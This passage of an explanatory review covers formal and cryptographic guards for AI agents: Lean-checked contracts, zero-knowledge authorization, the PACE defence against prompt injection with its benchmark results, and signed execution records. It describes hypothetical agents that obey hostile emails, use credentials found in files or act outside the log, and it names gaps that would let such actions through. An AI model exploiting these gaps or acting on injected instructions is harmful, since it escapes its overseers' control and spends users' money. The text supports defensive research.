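This can prevent an agent from proving that an action is safe when outside parties are free to change their minds. Suppose a contract allows a refund only while an approval is in force, and a manager can withdraw that approval at any time. The model must then include the possibility of a withdrawal during the refund, so the agent can't prove that the refund is safe. To make the proof possible, the approval service would have to guarantee that the approval stays in force until the refund has gone through, as it does in He and Yu's design.

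### What the guarantee depends on

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds from start to finish, whatever the agent requests, and they have checked the mathematics in Lean. The theorem holds regardless of the agent's intentions, so it covers an agent that follows instructions in a hostile email or works for the other party. It assumes that the proof checker is sound, the tool models cover everything that can happen, the Airlock runs as described, and the agent has no other way to act.

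Much depends on that last assumption. The paper suggests running the agent in a sandbox that has no access to the Airlock's credentials. The sandbox would also have no network connection, except to the model's provider if the contract allows it. If the model runs on the provider's servers, the provider also receives whatever the agent sees, so the parties have to decide whether that is acceptable.

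The Airlock protects the family's actual money and passport only if its records also match reality. If a hotel adds a fee that the booking tool's model rules out, the recorded total can stay below €2,000 while the family pays more.

Ciliberto and colleagues haven't measured how often agents find the proofs in time or how much useful work they complete. They expect language models and automated proof tools to do most of the searching. They also say a proper test should report completed tasks alongside violations and rejected calls.

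### Proof without disclosure

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A company could use one to check that an agent's request satisfies a policy without seeing the private facts behind it. For example, an agent could prove that an order is within its spending limit without revealing the limit.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, built a prototype. The agent proves that it knows a secret key *k*, a random number *ρ*, a set of private attributes *x* and a plan *q* for which

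Poseidon(*k*, *ρ*) = *id*, SHA256(*q*) = *h* and *P*(*x*, *q*) = 1

Poseidon and SHA256 are functions that turn data into a short fingerprint. The first equation ties the proof to the agent's public identity, *id*, and the second ties it to the fingerprint of one plan, *h*. In the third, *P* is the policy, which equals 1 if the attributes and the plan satisfy it. The gateway receives *id*, *h*, a single-use number and a time. It verifies the proof and rejects it if the number is a repeat or the time is outside the permitted window.

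Over 20 runs of one small policy, the agent took an average of about 352 milliseconds to make a proof, and the gateway took an average of about 309 to verify it. Both times include starting a program, so the cryptography itself is faster. Each proof was 805 bytes. A more complicated policy would probably take longer to prove.

The three equations don't require anyone to vouch for the attributes. Unless the policy itself checks something like an employer's signature, an agent could presumably invent attributes that satisfy it. The prototype also has only 531 constraints (the arithmetic conditions that make up the proof), whereas computing SHA256 inside such a proof normally takes tens of thousands. It may therefore take the fingerprint in the second equation as given, in which case the proof wouldn't show that the plan the policy checked is the plan with that fingerprint.

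Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández acknowledge other gaps. The cryptography requires a trusted setup, and nobody independent has audited the prototype. The prototype also doesn't tie the proof to the circumstances of the request, although their general model does. Most importantly, the proof covers the plan the agent submitted, not what the software runs afterwards, so a payment service, for example, would still have to compare the payment with the approved plan. They suggest adding trusted hardware or execution receipts to close this last gap.

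### PACE and its looser version

PACE, a system built by Li and colleagues, passes the evidence behind each decision to a separate program, which rechecks it. It makes two checks just before a tool runs. The path check traces how secrets and untrusted text could influence a harmful call and looks for a way to cut every such path, usually by blocking the call. The effect check tests whether the user's request authorizes everything the call would do, using nine conditions, including the budget and the recipient.

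In the certified version, a call must pass both the path check and the effect check in the exact form in which it runs. Li and colleagues prove that data then can't reach a harmful effect along any path the system has recorded. But they ran all their experiments on a looser version, which can restore a call that the path check blocked if the effect check accepts it. The looser version can also apply a predefined repair without checking the repaired call, and let some low-impact calls through without authorization.

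Across eight benchmarks and three models, the looser version had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons, tied for lowest in 14 and did worse in three. On AgentDojo, the success rate of the most successful type of attack on GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 100% to 8.1%, while the agent's score for useful work fell only from 73.8% to 72.1%. On part of another benchmark, InjecAgent, 30.8% of attacks on the same model still succeeded. In a smaller test where attackers adapted to the defence, they achieved 21 of 30 goals against an unprotected agent and none against one protected by PACE.

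Li and colleagues also tested parts of the system separately, using Qwen-3.8-27B on a selection of tasks. The table shows the results on AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, AgentDyn.

| Version | AgentDojo attacks | AgentDojo useful work | AgentDyn attacks | AgentDyn useful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Path check only | 0.0% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Effect check only | 0.0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
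| Complete looser version | 0.0% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 33.3% |

Li and colleagues probably loosened the system because the path check, which stopped every attack in the table, also stopped most of the useful work. The certified version never overrides that check, so it would probably be impractical for many tasks. The effect check provided most of the protection while blocking less useful work. A company that installed the tested version would get protection that performed well in tests, but not the proven separation between untrusted text and harmful effects.

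### Receipts

A receipt doesn't prove that an action was safe, but it can show who approved the action and under which rules. Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, uses "proof" in this sense. The system creates a record for each important action in five steps:

1. It checks whether the action may go ahead.
2. It opens a record of the action.
3. It notes what the agent assumed.
4. It waits for a person's approval, if the action needs one.
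5. It records the outcome.

A blocked action gets a complete record too, so an auditor can distinguish a refusal from a missing log.

The record also shows how far an approval could be enforced. In some setups, the system can hold an action until somebody approves it. In others, it is notified only after the action, or relies on other software to enforce the decision. Without this detail, an auditor who saw only "approved" in the log couldn't tell whether a refusal would have stopped anything.

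Wang tested the system on 96 action records made from 24 templates. It chose the expected response every time, while a simple set of rules did so 58.3% of the time. The perfect score mostly shows that the system's categories match those of the test. Wang's company hasn't published the cases or the exact decision rules. A more informative result is that the records contained, on average, only 51.6% of the expected receipts, partly because some agent software reports an action only after it has happened.

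Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, set stricter conditions for a valid record. Their system issues a certificate for a run only if the record passes five tests:

- A valid contract authorized the run.
- A gateway allowed each action that had an effect.
- No effect followed a refusal.
- The signed entries form an unbroken chain.
- The record contains the declared information needed to replay the run.

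In one example, an agent looks up two weeks of share prices. If it also tries to buy shares and the gateway refuses, any purchase recorded after the refusal invalidates the whole record. If somebody later changes the recorded prices, the entry no longer matches its fingerprint. An early prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds to a minimal task and 4.4% to a heavier load.

These tests can't detect an action that was never recorded. If an agent bought shares directly with a password it had found in a file, the record could still pass. Rhodes and Kang therefore want a single component to hold all the credentials that can change anything, and to have each action recorded before it takes effect. Even then, the contract only has to be valid when the system records the action, so the record would still pass if somebody revoked the contract just before the effect became permanent.

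After an incident, such records can still help expose an unauthorized change that the finished work doesn't show, as in Santos-Grueiro's τ-bench tests, but they can't prevent one.

### A correct proof of the wrong rule

The main objection to all of these designs is that a proof is only as good as the rule and tool descriptions it relies on. Ciliberto and colleagues themselves give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. The agent could prove that every booking satisfies the contract and still book a useless trip.

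*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) tests a system in which the model only proposes actions. Each proposal has conditions that must be true before and after it runs, and Lean checks that they hold. On a simulated file system, this blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil inserted, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns. It blocked no legitimate requests to delete or overwrite files, but it missed the target, set in advance, of blocking 95% of the unsafe actions.

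The other third got through because the conditions didn't cover them, not because Lean made a mistake. Koomullil points out that the log made it possible to see exactly which conditions to extend. That is an advantage over a filter that fails for no clear reason. But in the test, Koomullil knew which actions were unsafe. In ordinary use, an unsafe action that meets all the conditions looks like a safe one until somebody notices the damage.

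Ciliberto and colleagues suggest having an AI system draft each contract, explain it in plain language and look for results that satisfy it but that nobody wants. Before the family signs, the system might show them a trip with a flight to one city and a hotel in another. This seems promising, but nobody has tested it. They also suggest reusing the descriptions of common tools, so that experts can examine a payment tool once instead of for every contract.

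Ciliberto and colleagues want the parties to record who answers for each remaining assumption and what evidence supports it. If a payment provider changes its rules, the parties can find the contracts that depended on the old ones. Some assumptions will remain uncertain. For example, a hotel could write its description to win a good rating from the model, and the agent would then have a valid proof for booking a bad hotel. They recommend testing the model on such descriptions before both sides agree to use it.

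Ordinary gates have the same weakness, since they also depend on rules that someone wrote and on accurate descriptions of the tools. A formal proof can still catch mistakes in applying a good rule. ScopeGate's early prototype had the right spending limit, but its check let through a payment of "not a number". Requiring the agent to prove that the payment was within the limit would have blocked it, because no such proof exists.
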